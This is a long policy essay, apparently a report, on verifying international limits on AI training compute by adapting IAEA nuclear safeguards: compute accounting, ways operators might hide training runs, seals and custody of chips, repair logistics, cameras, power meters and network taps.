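Baker and colleagues want auditors to assume high utilisation, because a low assumption would let a skilled operator finish the declared work early and secretly use the chips for the remaining hours. But a high assumption would cause false alarms about honest operators. To reduce these, they suggest that auditors estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice and help operators reach it, perhaps for a fee. They concede that this help would be a form of technology transfer and would raise the usual political objections. They also think it would improve utilisation only to a limited extent, since developers already commonly achieve around 50% utilisation in training.

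Duplicated operations cause a different error. During training, a chip can sometimes repeat a calculation faster than it can fetch the earlier result from memory. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who claims a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The claim may be an honest count of model FLOP, but it omits 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP that the chips performed.

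The second option in Baker and colleagues' scheme deals with this by estimating hardware FLOP from physical measurements and capping the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP that the operator may claim. If the cap is too high, the operator can hide computation. Suppose measurements indicate 3 × 10^26 hardware FLOP, the operator declares 2 × 10^26 model FLOP, and the auditor accepts a ratio of 1.5. The declaration then accounts for all the measured FLOP. But if the true ratio was 1.3, the declared work used only 2.6 × 10^26 hardware FLOP, which leaves 4 × 10^25 for something else. Banning duplicate computation would close the gap but make training substantially less efficient. This part of the calculation is easier for inference, which normally involves no duplicates.

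The remaining option compares the pattern of a workload's power use or data traffic with what the auditor expects from the declared work. A cheat might be able to fit the declared work into fewer chip-hours while preserving the pattern, and Baker and colleagues call for research into whether this is possible. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chips and found that, even under the restrictions most favourable to the auditor, a power reading alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 5.9% of declared capacity. If that share held for our whole site, which is a big assumption, the hidden work would be about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

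Baker and colleagues describe how an operator can also inflate W by declaring the same workload more times than it was run, or by submitting code padded with useless operations and then skipping them. An operator might also declare inference whose outputs can be predicted with far less work. Auditors could search for near-identical submissions, examine the code, and demand intermediate results that they can reproduce. Padded code appears to be the hardest of these tricks to counter.

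New hardware might eventually replace the estimates with verifiable records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "guarantee processors" that issue verifiable receipts for the work each device did. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a model, their receipts would combine into one for X + Y + Z, or into a statement that the total was below some limit, which would reveal less to the auditor. The paper acknowledges that an operator could evade this accounting by bringing in the output of undeclared computing and labeling it as training data.

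### Alternatives to counting compute

Given these difficulties, an auditor might prefer to account for something other than compute. Baker and colleagues compare six resources that AI development and deployment require by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. The more specific a resource is, the more auditors can leave unrelated activities alone.

| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
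|---|---|---|
| Compute | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Compute is the only resource that rates well on both specialisation and physical footprint. Algorithms are about as specialised, but they would fit on a small drive. Electricity needs power plants, but almost everything else uses it too. Large data centres often have their own substations, which makes their consumption easier to identify, though an operator could spread the chips out to make it less conspicuous. The ratings are coarse and rest on the team's judgement, but the ordering seems right. It gives a reason to choose compute over the alternatives, though it doesn't make utilisation easier to measure.

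### Is computation too intangible for safeguards?

Critics have doubted the comparison between AI and nuclear safeguards since OpenAI raised it in 2023. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, considers the nuclear model poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, and Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, object that the two technologies are very different. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, a summary of an article on the same theme, says that AI is intangible and therefore difficult to safeguard in the way that nuclear materials are, which is the objection that matters most for accounting. A policy brief from the Peace Research Center Prague describes data, algorithms and computing power as more elusive than nuclear material, but regards computing power as the most tangible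 of the three.

A related objection is that AI has too many legitimate uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary by Horowitz and Kahn, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) supports verification and proposes a way to record what goes in and out of AI clusters, but it also describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material.

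Supporters of compute governance answer that chips are physical objects, that a large training run needs thousands of them, and that very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI has traced to the companies that own them.

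How long the concentration will last is uncertain. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that it exists but calls it temporary, because Chinese firms have strong reasons to catch up. It also cites reports of large-scale smuggling as evidence that chips get past even tight controls. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a covert factory for frontier chips today, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years. Both positions can be right, because a country that openly builds its own chip industry doesn't need a covert factory. Inspectors could still count that industry's output if the country had joined the agreement.

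Epoch AI has traced 78% of the chips already in use to an owner, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of them, partly because it looked only for large facilities. An auditor who knows that a company owns a million chips may still not know which buildings they are in.

The larger weakness of the reply is that it addresses possession of chips, not their use. The critics are right that computation, unlike a chip, isn't tangible. But a chip's speed limits how much computation its owner can have done. A site with 1,000 of our example chips would need 116 days at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. This limit is informative about a small site, but at a site with 100,000 chips and a great deal of lawful work, it is far too high to help, and the auditor must rely on the balance.

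The dual-use objection is harder to answer because auditors have no equivalent to measuring uranium's enrichment, so they must learn something about the code and data.

### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

The commentary in AI Frontiers also contrasts nuclear weapons, which a state either has or lacks, with AI, whose strategic value increases continuously with performance. Any FLOP limit is therefore a convention, and it becomes outdated faster than the IAEA's significant quantity, because the plutonium a given bomb design needs doesn't change from year to year.

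The compute needed for a given level of AI ability does change. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce it by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slow end, the requirement would shrink eightfold, the size of the dispute over the significant quantity, in less than two years, and at the fast end in about six months. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. The table gives the amount needed later, and the error in our site's 90-day utilisation figure that would be enough to hide it:

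| When | FLOP needed | Error that would hide the run |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 | 1.3 percentage points |
| In one year, at 3 times a year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.43 percentage points |
| In one year, at 60 times a year | 1.7 × 10^23 | 0.02 percentage points |
| In two years, at 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.14 percentage points |
| In two years, at 60 times a year | 2.8 × 10^21 | 0.0004 percentage points |

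Even at the slow rate, the balance would soon need to be more precise than any proposed method could make it. *The Closing Window* adds that developers could eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer GPU were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

Growth in computing power, by contrast, is a reason to raise the limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of physical training compute at 4.5 times a year and improvement in algorithms at around 3 times. As training runs get bigger, a fixed limit covers a growing number of ordinary models. The IAEA has never had to choose between raising and lowering its limit for plutonium, but for compute the choice depends on the limit's purpose. A regulator should raise it to cover only the leading models, or lower it to keep a particular ability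 out of reach.

Reinforcement learning makes the declared figures harder to interpret. By the approximation in *Reuse your FLOPs*, generating R attempts at a problem takes 2R operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for a training update. If a developer generates ten attempts and trains on the one that succeeds, the attempts take 20 operations and the update takes 6, so about 77% of the operations are the same arithmetic as serving customers. A developer can include these operations in its declared figures, as *Thomson* does with its reinforcement-learning stages. But a dishonest developer could report them as customer service, and the auditor would have to find out how the outputs were used.

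*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at inference, by reasoning for longer or producing many answers and combining them. Neither the EU's 10^25 threshold nor the American reporting rule at 10^26, since revoked, covers inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests judging a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute, though it acknowledges that this measure is imperfect. Using this measure would require auditors to track inference compute for each model.

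A cheat could also hide a secret run among the site's inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of training to inference compute of about 1 to 4. At that ratio, our site would use about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for inference in a quarter, and a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would be only 4% of that.

Reinforcement learning also suits training spread over many sites, since the devices need to exchange fewer updates. If ten sites like ours each contributed 10^24 FLOP to a secret run, each would have to hide only 0.13 percentage points of utilisation, and none of their accounts would look wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at, for example, half the agreement's overall limit, so that small violations at declared and hidden sites can't add up to a large one. That margin wouldn't be enough for ten sites. Auditors would have to add up the remainders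 from all of an owner's sites, and if they had underestimated utilisation at every site, those errors would add up too.

Governments can at least revise a compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which defends thresholds as a practical but indirect proxy for risk, notes that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without the full approval of Parliament. Rival states would have to write a similar shortcut into their treaty, and lowering the threshold wouldn't make the auditors' estimates any more precise. Baker and colleagues doubt that an agreement could indefinitely prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of compute. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against those models' capabilities. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip manufacturing and perhaps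 large algorithmic experiments, though Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.

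## Seals and unbroken custody of equipment

The chip count and the compute balance both depend on what happens between an auditor's visits. Auditors who count 100,000 chips in January and again in April still don't know whether anyone opened the servers in February to disconnect a monitoring device. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem and address it mainly with seals, backed up by cameras. An IAEA brochure describes the seal as the Agency's most frequently used safeguards equipment.

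A safeguards seal shows whether someone has opened a container, hatch or cabinet, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. An inspector runs a wire around the item and joins the ends in a device no larger than a coin. If the seal and the container are both intact at the next inspection, the inspector can treat the contents as unchanged and need not measure them again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered an item since inspectors last verified it. The IAEA's *small device big effect* explains that inspectors also seal their own cameras and other instruments so that an operator can't interfere with them unnoticed.

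### The main types of seal

The IAEA has used the metal cap seal since the 1960s. An inspector threads a multistranded wire through a metal base and snaps a double copper cap onto it. The cap and base have unique markings on their inside surfaces, which are hidden while the seal is closed. At a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and fits a new seal. The inspector then takes the old seal to Vienna, where staff check its markings. The seal is cheap and robust, but the inspector leaves the site without knowing whether the removed seal was genuine.

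The IAEA designed the metal seal's successor, the field-verifiable passive seal, partly to remove that delay, according to *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021). The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with patterns etched into its parts that a forger would have to reproduce. The inspector takes reference photographs when attaching it and checks it at the next visit with a handheld reader, which also records who attached the seal, where and when. The IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually to replace all the metal seals.

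A fibre-optic seal uses a bundle of thin, light-carrying strands instead of a wire. In one common type, closing the seal pushes a blade into the bundle, cutting some of the strands at random. When the inspector shines light into one end, the uncut strands produce a pattern of bright dots at the other. The inspector photographs this pattern to identify the seal, and anyone who cut the bundle and fitted a new one would have to match it.

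All of these seals are passive, so they need no power while in place. Electronic seals, which are active, send pulses of light around a fibre-optic loop and log the date and time whenever somebody opens or closes it. Inspectors can read the log at the site or remotely, and the same seal can record many openings. But these seals cost more, need a battery and contain electronics that the site's owner may distrust. A data centre operator worried about espionage would probably accept an aluminium seal with no circuitry more readily than a foreign device that transmits.

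The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, including more than 17,000 passive ones. It reports 26,000 for 2023, and the total for 2025 was just over 24,000. These figures exclude seals that inspectors did not check during the year.

An adversary has three broad ways to get past a seal: open it and repair the damage, replace it with a copy, or leave it alone and enter the container by another route. Inspectors therefore examine the container as well as the seal's identity and condition. Reviews of seal programmes recommend replacing individual seals periodically, because a seal that stays in place for years gives an adversary longer to plan an attack. They also warn that a weakness in a design remains useful to an adversary for as long as inspectors use that design, which is a concern with a metal seal design from the 1960s.

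### What it costs to lose continuity of knowledge

Iran has removed IAEA seals openly. In 2005, according to *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, it notified the Agency, removed seals and resumed uranium conversion, and the Board of Governors held an emergency meeting within days. In January 2006 Iran removed seals at its enrichment facility in Natanz, and in early February the Board referred the case to the UN Security Council. The seals gave governments a dated event that nobody could dispute, but they didn't prevent anything or expose a secret, since Iran had announced the first removal.

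The loss of cameras did more lasting damage. In June 2022 Iran removed cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, some of it in workshops that made centrifuge parts. The Agency could no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran had produced.

Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed several of the facilities that month. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, an Associated Press story, reports that Iran readmitted inspectors to undamaged sites under a deal reached in Cairo in September 2025. Iran halted the deal later that month, when the UN reimposed sanctions. Some access continued, and the IAEA (2025) told its Board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the unaffected facilities.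 They had not returned to the bombed facilities, which caused most of the concern.

The Agency asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the damaged plants. At the end of July 2025, it also reminded Iran of the Agency's timeliness goal for detecting a diversion (IAEA, 2026). By then inspectors had been unable to check the uranium for about seven weeks, well past the one-month goal in the 2001 glossary. In January 2026 the Agency warned that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to a later IAEA (2026) report.

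A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*, the IAEA reported that it still didn't know what had happened to the stock and that verification was "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. On 13 November 2026 the Agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. The Bushehr power plant was the only facility inspectors had recently managed to visit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

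The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) puts the missing stock at 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Agency calculated the 440.9 kg figure before the June 2025 strikes, and reports still use it 17 months later because no inspector has measured the uranium since.

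Iran also has a plant over which the IAEA never had continuity of knowledge. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), a pan-Arab newspaper, reports that Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The Agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Seals can only preserve knowledge that inspectors already have, so they can't establish what is in a plant that was declared but never visited.

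If inspectors got back in, they could recover some of the knowledge they have lost. Uranium doesn't disappear, so they could find the stock, measure it and compare the result with the old figure. Lost production records are much harder to replace, as happened with the centrifuges.

Both problems would arise if a data centre's operator shut auditors out for 17 months. When the auditors returned, they could recount the chips, test a sample and largely re-establish where the chips were, but not what the chips had done. In the 518 days between the first strikes on Iran and the November report, our example site could have completed about 179 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

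### Chips that stay switched off

The shutdown rule appears in a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the coalition's technical body can't adequately verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must power them off. Inspectors, or another method the body has approved, must then continually verify that the chips stay off.

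The draft treats custody of chips much as the IAEA treats custody of nuclear material. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips into declared facilities. It would submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, which addresses the false scrapping described earlier.

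The draft's list of verification methods includes inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, among others, but not seals. The list is not exhaustive, though, and the commentary cites the IAEA's seals as a precedent. Seals would suit the purpose well because a sealed rack needs no attention and checking it reveals nothing about the owner's code or data. At 50 chips per rack, our site would need 2,000 seals, and 12 such sites would need about as many as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. Sealing the doors of a storeroom would take far fewer.

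Many server racks have removable side panels and perforated doors, so a wire seal through the door handle would be weak evidence that nobody had reached the chips. Auditors would have to fit solid covers or put the chips in closed containers. They could also seal the main electrical switches, but an operator could bypass them with generators, since 5,000 chips draw only 7 megawatts. A seal on the racks would reveal the tampering in either case, if somebody checked it in time.

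How soon someone has to check depends on whether the rule concerns the chips' location or their shutdown. Chips in a sealed store can't contribute to a training run until someone takes them out and installs them, so an auditor might reasonably check the store every few weeks. But if the chips stay in their racks, an operator could break the seals and restart the whole site, which would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP after about seven hours at 40% utilisation, plus the time needed for the restart. With only 5,000 of the chips, it would take about six days. The draft suggests that inspectors might be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, which would be too slow if the whole site were restarted.

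The metal cap seal is a poor choice for idle racks because inspectors might not discover a breach for months and might then have to wait for confirmation from Vienna. An electronic seal that immediately reported every opening would work better, as would having inspectors live near the site. Auditors could also have the chips moved into storage, so a violator would have to reinstall them before using them.

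The IAEA sometimes uses two independent measures, called dual containment and surveillance, for material that is hard to re-verify, so that one failure doesn't end its continuity of knowledge. The IAEA reports that it approved this arrangement for a dry storage facility in Brazil between July 2024 and June 2025. Idle chips are easier to re-verify than spent fuel, but a second measure would still help, because a false alarm about a restarted data centre could start a crisis between rival states.

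MIRI's draft treaty has no better remedy than the IAEA does if a government expels the inspectors. It does mention chips that the treaty's governing council could deactivate remotely if it were unable to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms secure enough to resist a covert attack by a capable state. They expect that until monitoring technology matures, chips will have to be either monitored continuously on site or shut down.

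### Repairs at a working site

A cask of spent fuel can stay sealed for years, but a working cluster needs frequent repairs. Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about 78% of them attributed to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Scaling those numbers to our site gives a rough repair rate:

- Chip-days in Meta's record: 16,384 × 54 = 884,736.
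- Interruptions per chip-day: 419 ÷ 884,736 ≈ 0.00047.
- Interruptions at a site with 100,000 chips: about 47 a day, or 17,300 a year.

The calculation assumes that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, that our chips are as reliable as Meta's, and that the whole site is busy. It also leaves out planned maintenance and faults that never stopped Meta's training run. The largest unknown is how many interruptions require somebody to open a server. Software can often restart the job on other machines, and a technician may fix a faulty cable from outside. The table gives three possibilities and assumes that an inspector spends 30 minutes on each opening, to check the old seal, watch the repair and apply a new one:

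| Share of interruptions that need an opened server | Openings per day | Openings per year | Inspector person-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1,700 | 108 |
| 50% | 24 | 8,600 | 540 |
| 78% (every hardware problem) | 37 | 13,500 | 843 |

Even the lowest estimate is more than twice the IAEA's yearly cap of 50 person-days for a reactor. At the highest estimate, repairs at a single data centre would break more than half as many seals as the IAEA verifies worldwide in a year. The true figure could fall outside this range, but an inspector would have to live near a large site to attend every repair.

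Nuclear inspectors expect a similar difficulty in Sweden, where the operator of a planned repository will pack and bury spent fuel for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, someone will have to seal transport casks at one plant and remove the seals at the repository about once a day. Sending inspectors each time would heavily burden the IAEA. Operators may currently apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator who did both unsupervised could open a cask, take something out and reseal it.

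Data centre repairs fit this compromise badly, because a technician opens and closes the same server within an hour or so. Operators could instead save up the repairs and do them once a week. At 24 openings a day, with eight chips to a server, the backlog would put about 1,300 chips out of use by the seventh day. On average over the week, around 0.7% of the site's chips would be out of use, which seems tolerable. Inspectors could then come once a week and watch several technicians at a time, though the total number of openings would stay the same.

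Electronic seals that log each opening are another solution. The operator could open servers when necessary, and auditors would later compare the log with the repair records and question any opening the records didn't explain. An opening that matched a real repair could still hide a violation, since the technician might replace a faulty chip and add an undeclared cable in the same visit. The log would give auditors the time of each opening, but they would need camera footage or a spot check to learn what the technician did.

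Auditors could also seal only the devices that monitor the servers, as IAEA inspectors do with their own cameras. A network tap or power meter should need opening much less often than a server, whose chips run hot. Sealing only the monitoring devices would probably be enough for the location rule, where a recount can correct mistakes. It would be weaker for the use rule, because someone with free access to the servers could route data around a tap without touching its seal.

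### Enclosures that engineers still have to build

A better long-term solution is to make the server's own case reveal tampering. The IAEA already does this on a small scale. It says its current surveillance cameras sit in tamper-indicating containers with long-lasting batteries and several layers of physical and cryptographic protection. A camera uses little power and can work for long periods inside a closed box, but an eight-chip server and its share of the cooling use about 11 kilowatts, at our site's figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The case must let that heat out and let power and data cables in, and each opening gives a cheat a possible way in. Liquid cooling might help, since a few pipes are easier to protect than a wall of vents.

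Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture. Tamper-proofing is an ambitious goal for equipment that a capable state could keep in its own building for years. A more modest enclosure would be tamper-evident, like a seal covering the server's whole surface. Scher and Thiergart describe proposals for a more aggressive kind that would destroy the chip inside when it detected tampering. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the underlying security system in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the related mechanisms inside chips.

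An enclosure that destroys its contents would make false alarms expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or $250,000 for a server with eight. Our site has 12,500 such servers, so if 1% of the enclosures misfired each year, the owner would lose 125 servers a year, worth about $31 million. A false alarm from a tamper-evident enclosure would require a visit and a recount. For an agreement that must begin soon, a tamper-evident enclosure looks like the better choice, even though it would reveal a violation only after the fact.

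Someone would still have to open the enclosure to make repairs, but this could happen away from the data centre. Technicians could remove a faulty server with its enclosure intact, put in a sealed spare, and send the faulty one to a workshop where auditors would watch the repair and reseal the enclosure. This would require a stock of sealed spares, servers that technicians can exchange without opening the case, and a reader that can confirm each enclosure's identity in seconds, much as the handheld device does for the IAEA's new seal. Before rival states relied on any of this, they would want hostile teams to spend months trying to open the enclosures unnoticed, which is the kind of testing Baker and colleagues recommend for verification technology in general.

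## Cameras, sensors and remote data from data centres

An electronic seal's log records when someone opened a server, but not what they did inside. Nuclear inspectors fill gaps like this with cameras and radiation detectors that run unattended for months. Some of these instruments send their data to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, so inspectors can monitor a site without travelling there. An auditor of AI compute would want the same arrangement, but much of it would need different sensors.

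### From the sensor to headquarters

Inspectors use more than 100 types of equipment, according to *What equipment is used for IAEA safeguards activities?*, an article in the IAEA's Bulletin. Unattended monitoring systems stay on site when inspectors leave and record data such as radiation and temperature. For example, used reactor fuel is intensely radioactive, so a detector fixed beside the route out of a storage pond will register a spike whenever fuel goes past, and a camera pointed at the same spot will show the container. If the operator declared one transfer and the detector recorded two, the inspector can ask the operator to explain the difference.

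The data pass through several steps before anyone in Vienna sees them:

1. The camera or detector sits in a housing that shows signs of any tampering. It records at set intervals or when something changes.
2. Electronics inside the housing sign each record. The device holds a private key, which it uses to compute a signature that nobody without the key could produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the record, and the check fails if someone has altered a single pixel.
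3. The device encrypts the record, so that an outsider who intercepts it can't view it.
4. The record stays in local storage until the system transmits it or an inspector collects it. A broken connection therefore causes a delay, not a loss.
5. Software picks out the events that may matter, and an inspector compares them with what the operator declared.

The sensor has to sign its own data. If a computer in the next room did it, anyone with access to the connecting cable could substitute other data before they were signed. Time stamps or sequence numbers inside the signed records let reviewers notice missing or repeated images. A signature protects data only after they are recorded. If someone turns the camera towards a wall, its images will still have valid signatures, so inspectors also seal the mounting and check the view.

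The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, measuring instruments, unattended monitors and electronic seals exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025, which it credits to redundant, modular design and preventive maintenance. It defines availability as one minus the number of failures divided by the number of times a system was used, so the figure doesn't measure the share of hours each device works. The IAEA had also almost finished replacing its ageing cameras with current models. The IAEA (2015) counted more than 2,600 attended and unattended monitoring and measuring systems in operation in 2014. The figure of nearly 1,400 for 2025 counts only cameras, so the two figures don't show a decline.

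The IAEA has approved remote data transmission for routine use at reactors in the United Arab Emirates and relies on it at a spent fuel store at Chornobyl in Ukraine. Unattended equipment helped the Agency maintain continuity of knowledge in places that inspectors had difficulty reaching, particularly in Ukraine. Iran, by contrast, removed the cameras. The technology was much the same in both countries, but Ukraine wanted the Agency to keep watching. Remote data can replace some visits when distance or danger keeps inspectors away, but it requires the host's consent as much as a visit does.

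### Reviewing the footage

Inspectors at Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, review surveillance footage in Luxembourg, and most of it shows nothing happening. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, built a tool that inspectors train to recognise periods when something relevant may have occurred. According to the Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events needing focused manual review over six months from 700 to 11. Euratom is now introducing it across the EU.

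The 98% figure measures the work saved. How often the tool misses something important is harder to establish. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters and that inspectors tested it at length, but its short explainer gives no miss rate or test size. Test size matters because a tool that found all of 11 relevant events could still have a true miss rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence. If it found all of 300, that limit would fall to about 1%.

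By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised its own image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that the software substantially reduces review time, but doesn't give a percentage. It plans to add the European tool to its review software to complement its own. Approving software one facility at a time is slow, but it makes sense when the software learns from a particular camera's view.

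### Instruments that the operator also uses

Plant operators already have their own cameras, radiation monitors and scales. Installing a second set for inspectors costs money and takes up space, so the IAEA sometimes agrees to share their equipment, which it calls joint use. In the year to June 2025, national authorities supplied cameras and other hardware for shared systems and developed software to review the data.

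Sharing an instrument gives the operator some advantages over the inspector. The operator knows how the instrument performs, including what it is likely to miss, and may see the data first. Other governments may also doubt whether a conclusion drawn from the operator's own equipment is independent. The IAEA therefore requires the head of the Department of Safeguards to approve each arrangement. Every instrument gets a vulnerability analysis before the Agency authorises it, and for a shared system the Agency's specialists must also analyse the vulnerabilities that arise from how the two parties will use it. Where shared equipment falls short of the requirements, the parties must agree on extra measures to compensate. The Agency also wants to be involved while engineers are still designing the plant and the instrument.

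A sensor that signs its records with a private key can send the same record to both parties, and each can check it with the public key. Neither can forge a record, because checking a signature doesn't require the private key. An older kind of authentication uses one secret key for both signing and checking, so anyone who can check a record can also fake one. This suits a single owner but works badly between parties who distrust each other. Even with signatures, the parties must still agree on who makes the device and how the private key gets into it.

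Joint use would suit data centres because operators already collect much of the data an auditor would want. They meter electricity for billing, monitor temperatures to protect the chips and track utilisation to avoid wasting money. But most readings pass through computers that the operator controls. An auditor could use them as a cheap first source and add signed sensors at the few points where a false reading would do the most damage.

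### Cameras on racks and doors

Cameras come closest to transferring directly. The pictures would show people, doors, racks and boxes, and the IAEA's camera housings, image signatures and review methods would work as they do now. At one camera for every 20 racks, our site of 2,000 racks would need 100 cameras, or about 7% of the number the IAEA maintains worldwide. The doors and loading bays would need more.

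The saving in review time would probably be smaller at a data centre. Software can discard most events at a nuclear store because very few of them matter. At a working data centre, technicians open servers every day, and a camera system looking for chip removal must treat each opening as relevant. The repair rates estimated earlier imply between about 850 and 6,750 openings in six months at our site. At two minutes each, reviewing the middle estimate of 4,300 openings would take one person about 18 working days. Software could first match the footage to the repair records and pass on only the openings without a matching repair. An engineer would need to build and test that matching step, since there is no reason for the nuclear tools to include it.

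Idle chips are a better fit. The IAEA uses laser curtains, which scan the boundary of a storage area and detect anything that crosses it. By the end of 2024 the Agency had installed them at five facilities in four countries, as an alternative to sealing each cask of used fuel. A curtain around a hall of switched-off racks could replace many of the 2,000 seals that the shutdown rule might otherwise require. It would also alert the auditor as soon as somebody entered, if the data link worked.

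Fitting cameras to existing sites takes time. The IAEA and Canada are upgrading the equipment at Canada's operating reactors and the dry stores beside them. In the year to June 2025 they finished installing cameras at one site and were still discussing costs and funding for others. Data centres are easier to work in than reactors, but the operator would still have to agree on what each camera may film, and the footage would not show what the chips are computing.

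### Power meters

A power meter is ordinary hardware that measures current and voltage to record how much electricity a building, rack or server uses. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection and in the near term for identifying AI work, if auditors combine it with other signals.

A meter is most useful for checking the shutdown rule. Our site draws 140 megawatts at full load. Suppose lights, pumps and security equipment need 0.5 megawatts when the chips are off. If somebody restarts 1,000 chips, the load rises by 1.4 megawatts and the reading nearly quadruples. The auditor has to meter every supply, including any generators, but needs no information about code or data.

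At a busy site the same 1,000 chips are much harder to detect. A meter with an error of 0.5% could be wrong by 0.7 megawatts at full load, the draw of 500 chips, and changes in the weather also alter the cooling load. Ansari cites the training of BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, which consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Our site uses 3.36 million kilowatt-hours a day, so a run like BLOOM's would add about 0.1% to its electricity use, too little for a meter at the site boundary to detect.

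Metering each rack would reveal small loads but not their purpose, because training, climate simulation and financial modelling can all keep processors busy for weeks. Ansari finds no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. A radiation detector measures a property that the rule covers, but a lawful model and a forbidden one of the same size can draw almost the same power.

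Adding other measurements helps somewhat. Ansari reports that classifiers (programs that sort workloads into types) have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They used power and network traffic for the whole cluster, plus processor and memory activity on individual machines. If that accuracy applies equally to training and to other work, and 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, a classifier would flag about 9 or 10 training runs and about 50 other jobs, so more than four fifths of its alarms would be false. The test data also came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who try to disguise their work.

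For the use rule, power readings can at most put an upper bound on the amount of hidden work. The A100 measurements described earlier showed that a bound based on power alone may be too loose to rule out a forbidden run.

### Network taps

Chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data. A network tap copies that traffic without disturbing it. The copy contains far more information about the workload than a power reading does, including intermediate results and pieces of the model.

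It is also far too much data to keep. If each of our site's 100,000 chips sent 50 gigabytes a second, which is roughly what a fast modern network link can carry, the total would be:

- 100,000 × 50 gigabytes = 5 million gigabytes a second.
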